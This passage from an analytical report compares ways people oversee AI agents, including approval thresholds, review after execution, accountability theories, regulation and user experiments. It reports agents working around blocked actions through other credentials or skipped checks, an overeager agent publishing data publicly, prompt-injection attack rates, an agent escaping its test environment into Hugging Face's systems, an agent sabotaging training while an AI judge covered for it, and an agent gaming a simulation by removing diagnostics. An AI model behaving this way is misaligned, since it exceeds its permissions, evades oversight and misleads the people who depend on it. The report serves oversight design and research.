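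All four checks before execution depend on the agent accepting a refusal, unless the harness also blocks other ways to do the same thing. When Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, it's up to the agent to follow an instruction not to work around the block. Agents sometimes try to get around barriers. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an agent got a login error and began searching files for other credentials. In another, a safety check stopped a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Limits enforced by credentials work only if the agent can't reach a more powerful credential elsewhere.

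Even if the harness writes the log, an agent with wide access to the computer may be able to turn logging off. Anthropic's reviewer has rules against disabling logs and changing the agent's own permissions. A reviewer can miss such an action, so it is safer to keep the log on a system that the agent can't write to.

A check outside the agent doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, but it can still be inaccurate. Ji and colleagues found many misses among actions that Claude Code's reviewer never examined.

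### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, injected instructions and misalignment. Each affects the agent's cooperation differently.

An overeager agent understands what the user wants but does more than the user would approve. It may describe its actions accurately and still treat a refusal or an error as something to work around. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic reports that an automated reviewer blocked the attempt.

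An agent that makes an honest mistake would probably accept a refusal, but a reviewer may see no reason to refuse. If the agent believes a live database is a test copy, it will sincerely describe deleting the database as harmless, report high confidence and mislabel the action. Training the agent to be more honest wouldn't help, so the harness has to get the facts from another source, such as the database provider.

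An attacker who injects instructions into an agent may control everything it reports. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested 72 such attacks ten times each. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.8% when an automated reviewer checked its actions, so the outside check stopped most of the attacks that would have worked. None succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer. But only about 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so those models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. A firm can't count on that resistance against new kinds of attack.

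A misaligned agent pursues its own goal, so it might cooperate only while that serves the goal. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it didn't currently see such agents in practice, and it tuned its reviewer mainly to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes. A reviewer that judges actions can still catch a misaligned agent that hides its reasons, if the action itself breaks a rule. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

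A read-only credential prevents deletions from any of the four causes. It can't prevent harm the agent does with the access it still has. For example, if the small firm's agent is allowed to write the weekly summary of payments, it could leave out the €4,800. The owner should therefore compare the summary with her bank statement.

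## How much is delegated at each point, and who is responsible?

The five control points can be read as five degrees of delegation, with the small firm's owner handing over a little more in each row of the table. The table uses her own short list of irreversible actions and the first version of her authority limit.

| Control point | What she hands over | Monday's actions that need her consent |
|---|---|---|
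| Approving every action | Execution only | All twelve |
| Approval above €500 | Routine decisions | The €620 and €4,800 payments |
| Approval of irreversible actions | Decisions she can recover from | The €4,800 payment and the deletion |
| Decisions outside the authority limit | Every decision within the agent's mandate | The contract email |
| Review after execution | Every decision, subject to a later account | None |

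The top and bottom rows are where they should be, but the three in the middle don't have a natural order.

### Why the five points don't form a ladder

Let *H* be the set of actions that need a human's prior consent. The owner delegates everything outside *H*, so a smaller *H* means more delegation. One rule clearly delegates more than another if its *H* lies entirely inside the other's.

Approving every action gives the largest possible *H*, and review after execution gives an empty one. Every other rule falls somewhere between them.

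If the owner replaces her €500 threshold with her list of irreversible actions, she gives up the decision on the €620 payment but takes back the decision on the folder. The threshold and the list each cover a decision that the other doesn't, so she hasn't delegated more or less overall. Her authority limit covers only the contract email, which neither the threshold nor the list covers.

This is a *partial order*, in which some pairs have a ranking and others don't. Twelve actions allow 2¹², or 4,096, different versions of *H*, but a ladder on which each step adds actions to the previous one can include at most 13 of them.

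She could rank the sets by measuring them, but the ranking would depend on the measure. Monday's payments total €5,735. The threshold leaves her to decide on 95% of that money and the irreversibility rule 84%, so the threshold delegates less by value. The irreversibility rule delegates less if she counts mistakes, because she reviews two of the three under that rule and only one under the threshold.

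Some changes clearly increase or reduce delegation. Raising the threshold from €500 to €1,000 delegates more, because it removes the €620 payment from *H* and adds nothing. Combining rules delegates less, or the same amount. If the owner uses all three middle rules together, *H* contains four actions, including every action that any one of those rules would send her.

The order also depends on how she defines each control point, so the name of a control point is a poor guide to how much she delegates there. Under IMDA's broader reading of irreversible actions, *H* contains all twelve. Under her later, stricter authority limit, she decides about deletions, changed bank accounts and contracts, so *H* contains her whole irreversibility set.

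Two rules that treat Monday's actions the same way can still treat an unforeseen action differently. For example, the €5 donation to the football club needs consent only under the authority limit. IMDA recommends refusing by default when an agent attempts a new kind of action for which the organisation has no approval policy, or when the human supervisor can't be reached.

### What the sets leave out

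*H* records only whether an action waits for consent. An owner who reads the log every Friday and one who never opens it both have an empty *H*, though only the first can correct anything. *H* is also empty under a veto, even though an owner who is awake can stop a payment during the countdown. If she forbids an action altogether, she keeps that decision without receiving a request.

"Execution only" also understates what she delegates when she approves every action, because the agent still chooses what to propose. If a cheaper supplier exists but the agent never suggests switching, she can't approve the switch, however carefully she reads her twelve requests.

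Whoever decides whether each action belongs in *H* also holds part of the decision. Under the owner's first authority limit, a payment went through if the invoice bore a listed supplier's name. The fraudster wrote that name, and so in effect decided that the €4,800 payment wouldn't need her consent. More often, the decision is made by a tool's developer, who labels the tool as safe, or by an automated reviewer. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, software selected the only three cases that reached a person.

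### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. A manager who knows only what her subordinate has told her can approve or refuse a proposal, but has little basis for doing either.

Aghion and Tirole include overload and urgency among the factors that affect a subordinate's real authority. Approval prompts often involve both. A developer with a hundred requests can't investigate each one, and a developer who gets a request minutes before a deadline has no time to investigate it.

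A high approval rate doesn't show whether an owner has in practice delegated decisions to the agent. Suppose two owners each receive 100 requests, three of them harmful, and each refuses three. One investigates and refuses the three harmful ones. The other refuses three at random, so she has a 3% chance of stopping any particular harmful one. Both approve 97%, the same share as Claude Code's users, but the first has real authority over the agent's actions, while the second has in practice delegated them.

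The difference between the two owners is how often they catch commands that should be stopped. Anthropic's testers had to approve every command before it ran, but they would have approved most of the ones they should have stopped.

That isn't quite the same as full delegation, because a person with formal authority can start reading more closely tomorrow without anyone's permission. A person can also have real authority without approving actions in advance. An owner who studies the log each Friday and rewrites the agent's limits may influence its behaviour more than one who approves every request without reading it closely.

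IMDA suggests that organisations audit their human reviewers by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and very fast responses may indicate fatigue. These are sensible warning signs, but the two owners above would have identical rejection rates. A planted request, like the one in Anthropic's experiment, would be a better test.

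Aghion and Tirole also argue that keeping control has a drawback, because a subordinate with less real authority shows less initiative. This applies less well to AI agents. An employee may stop looking for better suppliers if her manager keeps overruling her, but there is no obvious reason why overruling software would reduce its initiative. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, also drop the economists' assumption that the agent has its own interests, and focus instead on misalignment and drifting behaviour.

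### Control without consent to each action

If real authority matters more than a signature, a person might control an agent without approving its actions one by one. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed an account of this kind in 2018, under the name *meaningful human control*. Baum and colleagues summarise its two conditions:

- *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different.
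- *Tracing* requires at least one person in the system's design or operation to understand what it can do and to be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

In Monday's fraud, the agent did not meet the tracking condition. The owner wanted to pay her supplier, but the agent would have paid whatever account number the latest email gave, whether or not the money would reach the supplier.

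An agent can also respond well to immediate reasons but miss broader ones. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a self-driving car that brakes and merges correctly but ignores the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues describe an email agent that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable, since the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The head could approve every refusal and never notice the pattern. An instruction to protect time for students, or a weekly review, would give her a better chance of correcting it.

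Herman Veluwenkamp has raised the difficulty that some moral reasons, such as preventing harm, apply to everyone, so an agent's response to them doesn't establish who controls it or who is responsible for it. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come from a person's role. The head of the group has a duty to these students because she supervises them. This reply limits the account to cases where somebody has such a role. The small firm has an obvious candidate, but a chain of agents run by several companies may not, and Baum and colleagues leave those cases for later work.

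### Blame without control

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can become a *moral crumple zone*. The operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

A person with formal authority but no real authority is in this position. Suppose the €4,800 request was the owner's fiftieth of the day and showed only an account number. The log will still record that she approved it, and her bank or the agent's developer can point to that record. Approving every action exposes her to the most blame, because her approval is recorded for everything the agent does. If she only reviews actions afterwards, nobody can claim that she agreed to the payment beforehand, though they can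 still ask why she let the agent make it.

A reasonable reply is that approvers still have some control. The owner could have read the request, phoned the supplier or set a stricter rule for new accounts. If fatigue always excused her, she would have less reason to pay attention.

The reply is much weaker for an employee who didn't choose the arrangement. Her employer decided how many approval requests she got, and the software's developer decided what each one showed. Both could have predicted that she would miss things. Investigators who look only at her approval will overlook the people who were best placed to prevent the loss.

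Baum and colleagues reject the idea that assigning more responsibility to one person leaves less for the others. The approver and the developer can each owe a full explanation for the same loss, so blaming the developer needn't excuse the approver.

### Answering for the instructions

Baum and colleagues argue that the human's main work should come before the agent starts, which they call *anticipatory oversight*. The human writes an agenda that covers the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back. Afterwards, the human inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. This amounts to combining an authority limit with review after execution, and using thresholds and similar triggers to identify cases that need prior approval.

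In return, she has to answer for any harm of a kind that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues call this *strict moral answerability* and distinguish it from blame. Answering means giving reasons, which may show that her decisions were right, or that they were wrong but excusable. She is open to blame only if she can show neither.

On this account, responsibility differs across Monday's mistakes. The owner is at fault for the deleted folder, unless she has a good excuse, because she let the agent delete records after five years when the firm had to keep them longer. If she had forbidden the agent to accept contracts and the software had failed to enforce her rule, its provider would have to answer for the contract. If the fraudster had got past every reasonable check, she would owe her supplier an explanation but deserve no blame.

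The philosopher David Shoemaker would object to that last case. He thinks people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors, replies that the owner had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against that type of harm. This is convincing for invoice fraud, which every firm knows about, but less so for a type of failure that nobody had imagined, since she would hardly have known what to guard against.

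Written agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control, because a manager can sign a policy as carelessly as she clicks "approve". Baum and colleagues concede this and claim only that their requirements make the illusion easier to detect. They also leave open who should pay compensation. They still conclude that organisations should postpone using high-risk agents that can't reliably follow an agenda people can inspect and revise, and they think the record so far suggests that current agents don't meet that standard.

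### An agent has nothing to lose

An employee who pays invoices knows that someone may read the log and that she could lose her job. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, notes that an AI agent has no job, reputation or liberty at stake, while the consequences of its actions fall on the people and institutions around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch *accountability asymmetry*.

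In one of the paper's examples, an agent is given the task of rescuing a failed physics simulation. It can make the simulation finish by loosening a numerical tolerance, or by removing the diagnostic that reveals the problem. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk her career. Engineers can retrain or restrict the agent afterwards, but that prospect gives the agent no personal reason to avoid the shortcut.

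Review after execution therefore delegates more to an agent than to an employee, even though *H* is empty in both cases. The employee works all week knowing that someone will check, whereas reviewing an agent's work only gives people a chance to find and repair the damage.

DeBardeleben argues that liability only determines who pays unless it leads to specific controls before the agent acts. DeBardeleben accepts much of the objection that nobody punishes an autopilot or a medical device either, and that the law gives manufacturers and users a reason to be careful by holding them responsible. Giving agents something to lose isn't clearly an improvement, because an agent with a stake in keeping its position might hide its mistakes or resist shutdown.

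An incident in July 2026 illustrates how much people decide before an agent's first action. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, an agent escaped from its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and no human had directed them step by step. DeBardeleben rejects the description of the agent as "rogue" because it was still pursuing the goal it had been given. OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced attacks, weakened its tendency to refuse them, and relied on containment that failed.

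DeBardeleben recommends that the process that proposes an action should never be its only approver and auditor. Adding a second AI model doesn't guarantee independence, though. In one of Anthropic's simulated cases, a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI judge that examined the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

### What official texts require

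The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act. The rule is binding law, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days before then delayed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For other high-risk systems, the date is in 2028. An agent that only pays a firm's invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants probably would.

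Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can monitor them, disregard, override or reverse their output, and stop them safely, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. It generally doesn't require prior approval, except for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

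Article 14's wording fits advice better than action. A person can disregard a recommendation, but she can't reverse an agent's deletion of the only copy of a file, so she can only override it beforehand. This is a good argument for reading the article as requiring prior approval, or at least a veto, for irreversible actions by high-risk agents. However, the text doesn't state such a requirement, and the measures it calls for depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context.

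Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness may also do little to change behaviour. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who had heard about incidents with agents were no more careful than those who hadn't.

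Singapore's framework is voluntary, but IMDA is much more specific about when a human should approve an action. It recommends approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median or opening a database outside the agent's work. Users can add their own limits, such as a maximum purchase size. For high-risk actions, an organisation can also require approvers to record their reasons, which should make careless approval harder.

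The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out principles for managing agents. It is a statement of scientific agreement, not a policy. Under its human oversight principle, humans should make decisions at defined points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Under a separate principle, people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the controls.

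| Control point | EU AI Act, Article 14 | IMDA | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | Not required; two people must confirm biometric identifications | Possible, but impractical at scale | Impossible for long chains of actions |
| Approval above a threshold | Left open | Recommended for high stakes; users can set amounts | Recommended according to risk |
| Approval of irreversible actions | Left open, but people must be able to override or reverse output | Recommended | Recommended according to reversibility |
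| Decisions outside authority limits | Left open | Recommended, with minimal access to tools and data | Covered by a separate principle of least privilege |
| Review after execution | People must be able to monitor and detect anomalies | Recommended, with audits of the human reviewers | Batch review is one option |

Bengio and colleagues also favour *graduated autonomy*, in which an agent earns looser approval requirements by proving reliable. This works only if "looser" has a clear meaning. Removing actions from *H* one group at a time clearly loosens the requirements, but replacing a threshold with a list of irreversible actions doesn't, because the agent gains some decisions and loses others. A good record on small payments would also be weak evidence that the agent can be trusted with contracts.

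The three texts divide responsibility differently. Baum and colleagues explain that the AI Act requires providers to design systems that people can oversee, and requires the organisations that use them to assign competent overseers. IMDA holds the deploying organisation accountable and recommends dividing the duties among named teams. At PwC Singapore, for instance, one person is accountable for the responsible use of an agent that drafts reports, a technical team builds and monitors it, and staff must check a draft before using it. Bengio and colleagues make whoever controls the environment an agent runs in responsible for reversing its effects, but they consider methods for attributing responsibility for agent failures to be at an early stage.

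## How do the five points compare in speed and harm prevented?

Reviewers prevent far more harm per hour at some control points than at others. The small firm's twelve actions are too few to show how large the difference is, so this example uses a larger company whose agents take 1,000 actions in one day. All the numbers in the example are invented.

Ten of the 1,000 actions are harmful. Two are irreversible and would cost $10,000 each. The other eight are reversible and would cost $500 each if nobody prevented or undid them, for a total of $24,000. One person does all the reviewing. Each check takes her 30 seconds and costs 50 cents at $60 an hour. She catches 60% of the harmful actions she sees if she has 100 checks or fewer, but only 10% if she has to check all 1,000.

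| Control point | Checks | Harmful actions she sees | Her time | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 1,000 | 2 irreversible, 8 reversible | 8.3 hours | $2,400 |
| Approval above a threshold | 100 | 1 irreversible, 5 reversible | 50 minutes | $7,500 |
| Approval of irreversible actions | 20 | 2 irreversible | 10 minutes | $12,000 |
| Decisions outside the authority limit | 40 | 1 irreversible, 3 reversible | 20 minutes | $6,900 |
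| Review after execution | 100 | 1 irreversible, 5 reversible | 50 minutes | $1,200 |

In the last row, she reads the same 100 actions as she does with the threshold, but after the agents have carried them out. She can't recover the irreversible loss, but she recovers 80% of the reversible losses she finds.

Approving every action takes fifty times as long as approving only the irreversible ones and prevents a fifth of the loss. But the threshold stops more harmful actions, 3.6 on average compared with 1.2 when only irreversible actions need approval. A company that worries more about many small errors than about one large one might prefer the threshold.

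The agents also lose time while they wait for her. If she takes five minutes to respond to each request, 1,000 requests add up to 83 hours of waiting across all the agents, while 20 requests add up to 100 minutes. Review after execution doesn't make the agents wait, which is its main advantage here.

### What would change the ranking?

The low catch rate is what makes approving everything so ineffective. If she caught a share *r* of all the harmful actions, she would prevent 24,000*r* dollars of loss, and her time would cost $500. Reviewing only irreversible actions prevents $12,000 and costs $10. Approving everything is therefore better when

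24,000*r* − 500 > 12,000 − 10

which means a catch rate above about 52%. Anthropic's coding testers were far below that, at about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The 60% catch rate for short lists may be too high, but even at 10%, the irreversible rule would do slightly better than approving everything. It would prevent $2,000 of loss for $10 of her time, while approving everything would prevent $2,400 for $500.

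The rule needs an accurate list. If a tool's developer had labelled one of the two irreversible actions as reversible, the rule would prevent only $6,000 of harm, less than the threshold prevents. If each irreversible harm has a probability *q* of being on the list, the list prevents more harm on average than the threshold only when *q* is above about 62%.

A sudden drop from 60% to 10% is also unrealistic, since people tire gradually. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, after which her catch rate falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. If the decline starts after 50 reviews and harmful actions are spread evenly, she catches about 76% of them over 100 checks and 26% over 1,000. In the invented day, the irreversible rule would then prevent $20,000 in harm, the authority limit $11,500,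 the threshold about $9,450 and reviewing every action about $6,100. The authority limit overtakes the threshold because its 40 checks end before she gets tired.

Turan applied this model to 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. Assuming a reviewer who starts to tire after 50 reviews, the best policy sent her 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when she reviewed everything. These figures depend on the assumed fatigue, so a company can't use them to determine how many requests its own reviewers can handle.

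An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by having an agent propose many harmless actions before a malicious one. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer starts to tire after 25 reviews. If the harness sends her 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. If it sends her only 26% of routine actions, she has not started to tire by then and the attack fails.

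### Checks that save time

A check can also save time, because an early mistake in a long task may spoil the steps that follow. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate the fastest schedule of checks for such tasks in *When Should Users Check?*. Each check interrupts the user, but if she finds an error late, she has to trace it to its source and the agent has to redo every step from there.

The best schedule for checks depends on how reliable the agent is. For a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule under the model is to check nearly every step if the agent gets each one right 70% of the time or less. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, one check at the end is enough.

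Zhou and colleagues then asked 48 people to supervise simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Scheduled checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early in the task, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

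These results favour checking partway through when errors can spread, even if every step is reversible. But six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, so the saving would probably be smaller with an agent that rarely fails. The experiment also measured time rather than harm and didn't include people who approved every step. In separate simulations, tasks took longer with either very few or very many checks.

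### An experiment with three permission designs

Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026) measured which AI agent actions people stop under different rules. Yan analysed results from 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing travel plans.

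The user's requests called for eleven of the actions. The other seven were overreach: phoning the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, posting publicly about the trip, buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer that could allow an action or refer it to the user but couldn't block it. The reviewer allowed eight actions and referred ten, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

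| | Approving each action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions through.

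Few of the rules settled a decision in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. For private information, "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach without blocking anything the user had requested, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

They then approved most of what the assistant asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. If participants had approved these prompts at the same rate as the people asked to approve every action, the group would have blocked about 61% of overreach, almost the same as the 59.6% those people blocked. The weaker protection therefore came from how people answered prompts rather than from careless "allow" rules.

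Yan didn't ask people with rules why they approved more, so the data can't show the reason. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. Selection could also explain part of the difference in approval rates, because people who strongly objected to a category could choose "never" and so saw no prompts for it. Selection can't explain the overall result, which counts those blocked actions too.

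People's earlier preferences weren't a reliable guide either. Before the simulated day, participants said whether they would let an assistant take certain kinds of action. In the group with rules, people who had answered "never" to an example of overreach later saw a prompt for the matching action 56 times, and they approved it 24 times. All three groups reported feeling in control, so a company can't judge a permission system by asking users whether they feel in control.

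The rules reduced prompts from 18 to 10.9 but cut total time by only about 13 seconds, with a confidence interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. People spent about 98 seconds on prompts and, by subtraction, about 31 seconds writing the rules. If they kept the same rules and pace on a second day, they would need about 98 seconds, compared with 142 for approving every action, but this would not reduce the overreach they approved.

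Yan's recruitment method weakens the comparison somewhat. The study first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later added participants only to the group with rules, to bring its size closer to the others. These later recruits may have differed from the rest, so Yan repeated the analysis with only the original random sample. The gap between the group with rules and the group approving each action grew to 25 points. The late recruitment therefore doesn't seem to have created the effect, but this check included only 16 people with rules, and its confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points.

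The setting was artificial too, since nobody's money or messages were at risk and the session took about 11 minutes. The four categories were broad, and three of them contained both wanted and unwanted actions, so "ask" was often a reasonable choice. Narrower rules, such as allowing messages only to certain people, might have worked better. The designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

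### Why catch rates differ so much

Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach when they approved each action. That is more than four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's coding testers stopped, but the results are compatible because the tasks were very different.

In Yan's simulated day, the agent overreached in seven of the 18 actions, so attentive participants soon learned to expect it, whereas each coding tester saw only one dangerous command. Frequent harm seems to have kept Yan's participants alert, and probably did the same in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, though neither experiment varied how often harm occurred.

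Yan's participants also had nothing to do except supervise, and they decided on only 18 actions, at about eight seconds each. The prompts described actions in everyday language instead of code. Before the task, Yan asked participants eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. Five of the questions described something the user hadn't requested, such as reading her private messages, and this probably made participants look out for overreach.

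The danger is less likely to explain the gap, since a clearly dangerous command should be easier to refuse than $12 travel insurance. Decisions also varied widely between actions. Among people who reviewed each action, 88% allowed the call to the airport and 21% allowed the public post. Any catch rate, including the 60% in the invented day, therefore depends heavily on which actions the reviewer sees.

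Yan's participants who reviewed each action also mistakenly refused about 6% of the actions the user had requested. At that rate, someone who reviewed every action in the invented day would refuse about 58 of the 990 harmless ones, while someone who reviewed only the 20 irreversible actions would refuse about one harmless action. The asking rule described earlier counts these refusals as a cost. At $20 each, they would cost nearly $1,200 if every action were reviewed and about $20 if only the irreversible ones were.

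### Harm in flagged sessions

Experiments can give every group the same harmful actions, but they can't fully reproduce real work. Anthropic examined flagged Claude Code sessions from real use and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the gap also appeared at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

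Users chose their own mode, and some use manual approval for their most dangerous work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto says he leaves automatic mode and checks each call himself when a session involves live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual approval is the safer choice for that work.

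Flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automated ones. Serious harm would then occur in 63 of the flagged manual sessions (6.3%) and 72 of the flagged automated ones (2.4%). Automated review would have the lower rate among flagged sessions but more harmful sessions overall. These counts are invented because Anthropic doesn't report the real ones. The safety systems might flag more automated sessions if, for example, they also respond to dangerous attempts that the reviewer blocked.

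Many users in manual approval mode had also written rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, so some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from actions that nobody reviewed. The comparison is still useful, but it compares the two modes as people use them rather than an automated reviewer with an attentive human.

To measure the effect of the mode itself, Anthropic would have to assign users or sessions to each mode at random and count harm in every session, flagged or not. The experiment with 1,053 testers avoided the selection problem by giving both reviewers the same commands, but its setting was artificial. Both kinds of evidence favour automated review, and their weaknesses differ, so together they are more convincing than either alone.

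### Longer runs and more output

Automated review reduces interruptions. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under Claude Code's previous default. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with automated review than with manual approval. Gomes and McPeak report that automated review at Cursor interrupts about 7% of chats, and that some large customers previously saw about 40% of their agents' actions blocked. Sandboxes also reduce interruptions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites an Anthropic figure that letting actions run freely inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

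A system that removes most prompts will almost inevitably run longer between them, so these figures don't show that the agents get more useful work done. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, describes a longer run that did help. He started an agent at 10 pm, it worked until 5 am, and in the morning he had three pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code). Under manual approval, the agent would probably have stopped at the first prompt and waited all night.

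Anthropic provides the broadest figure on output. It found that among its Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted automated review, users of that mode produce about 25% more pull requests. This could reflect the time they save on prompts. But people who choose the mode may already be more productive, more experienced with agents or working on tasks that suit agents, and Anthropic doesn't report adjusting for such differences. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality, and a team could increase it by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

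When agents produce more, people also have more to check. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers agreed that agents had reduced their workload, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Nearly two-thirds found at least five of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. People may therefore spend some of the time they save on approvals reviewing results.

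### How the points combine

A company can combine control points. In the invented day, suppose the reviewer decides on both irreversible actions and actions outside the agents' authority. One harmful action falls in both groups, so she has fewer than 60 checks. They take about half an hour and prevent $12,900 of loss, $900 more than checking irreversible actions alone.

She could then read another 40 actions after execution. If these include three of the remaining reversible harms, she recovers $720 on average. Approving the same 40 actions in advance would prevent $900, but the agents would have to stop 40 more times. Reviewing them afterward is better if each stop costs more than $4.50 and she reads the log before the losses grow. The whole combination takes about 50 minutes, the same as the threshold alone, and prevents $13,620 in harm instead of $7,500.

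Suppose an automated reviewer checks every action before it runs and performs as well as Claude Code's did in Anthropic's March tests, missing 17% of harmful actions and blocking 0.4% of harmless ones. On average, it would prevent $19,920 of the $24,000 and wrongly block about four actions. Irreversible actions would account for $3,400 of the remaining expected loss.

The human would save another $2,040 if she caught 60% of the irreversible harm that the automated reviewer missed, but only $170 if she caught 5%, which is about the share of commands missed by Anthropic's automated reviewer that its testers caught. Twenty checks cost $10, so they are worthwhile at either rate. Her review helps most when she can find out something the software can't.

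Software can also identify the cases that need a human. The monitor built by Hossain and colleagues separates clear violations from actions it can't classify because information is missing. Of 120 violations, it flagged 107, missed seven and couldn't classify six. Of 120 harmless actions, it wrongly flagged five and couldn't classify two. If the harness blocked the flagged actions and sent only the unclassified ones to a person, that person would review eight of the 240 actions.

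Hossain and colleagues suggest this division of work but haven't tested it with people. In their tests, the software blocked everything it flagged or couldn't judge. This cut one agent's unsafe runs from 52 to 6 out of 120 and its completed harmless tasks from 104 to 100. But when the monitor's records were incomplete, blocking every uncertain action let only 76.7% of harmless tasks finish. A human would be most useful in that situation, as long as the request shows what information is missing.

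Some products and companies already combine control points. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Engineers at Nuro use automated review but forbid the most dangerous commands. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the platform engineering manager set the automated reviewer not to approve messages to other people. The Nuro and Garner Health accounts come from Anthropic, which sells the product they use. They illustrate possible arrangements but do not measure how much harm those arrangements prevent.

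People use controls before agents act much more than review afterward. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions and 53% restricted agents' access, but only 20% logged or audited what agents did. Many of the developers would therefore have no good way to find harmful actions they had approved by mistake. Those who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to use other safeguards.

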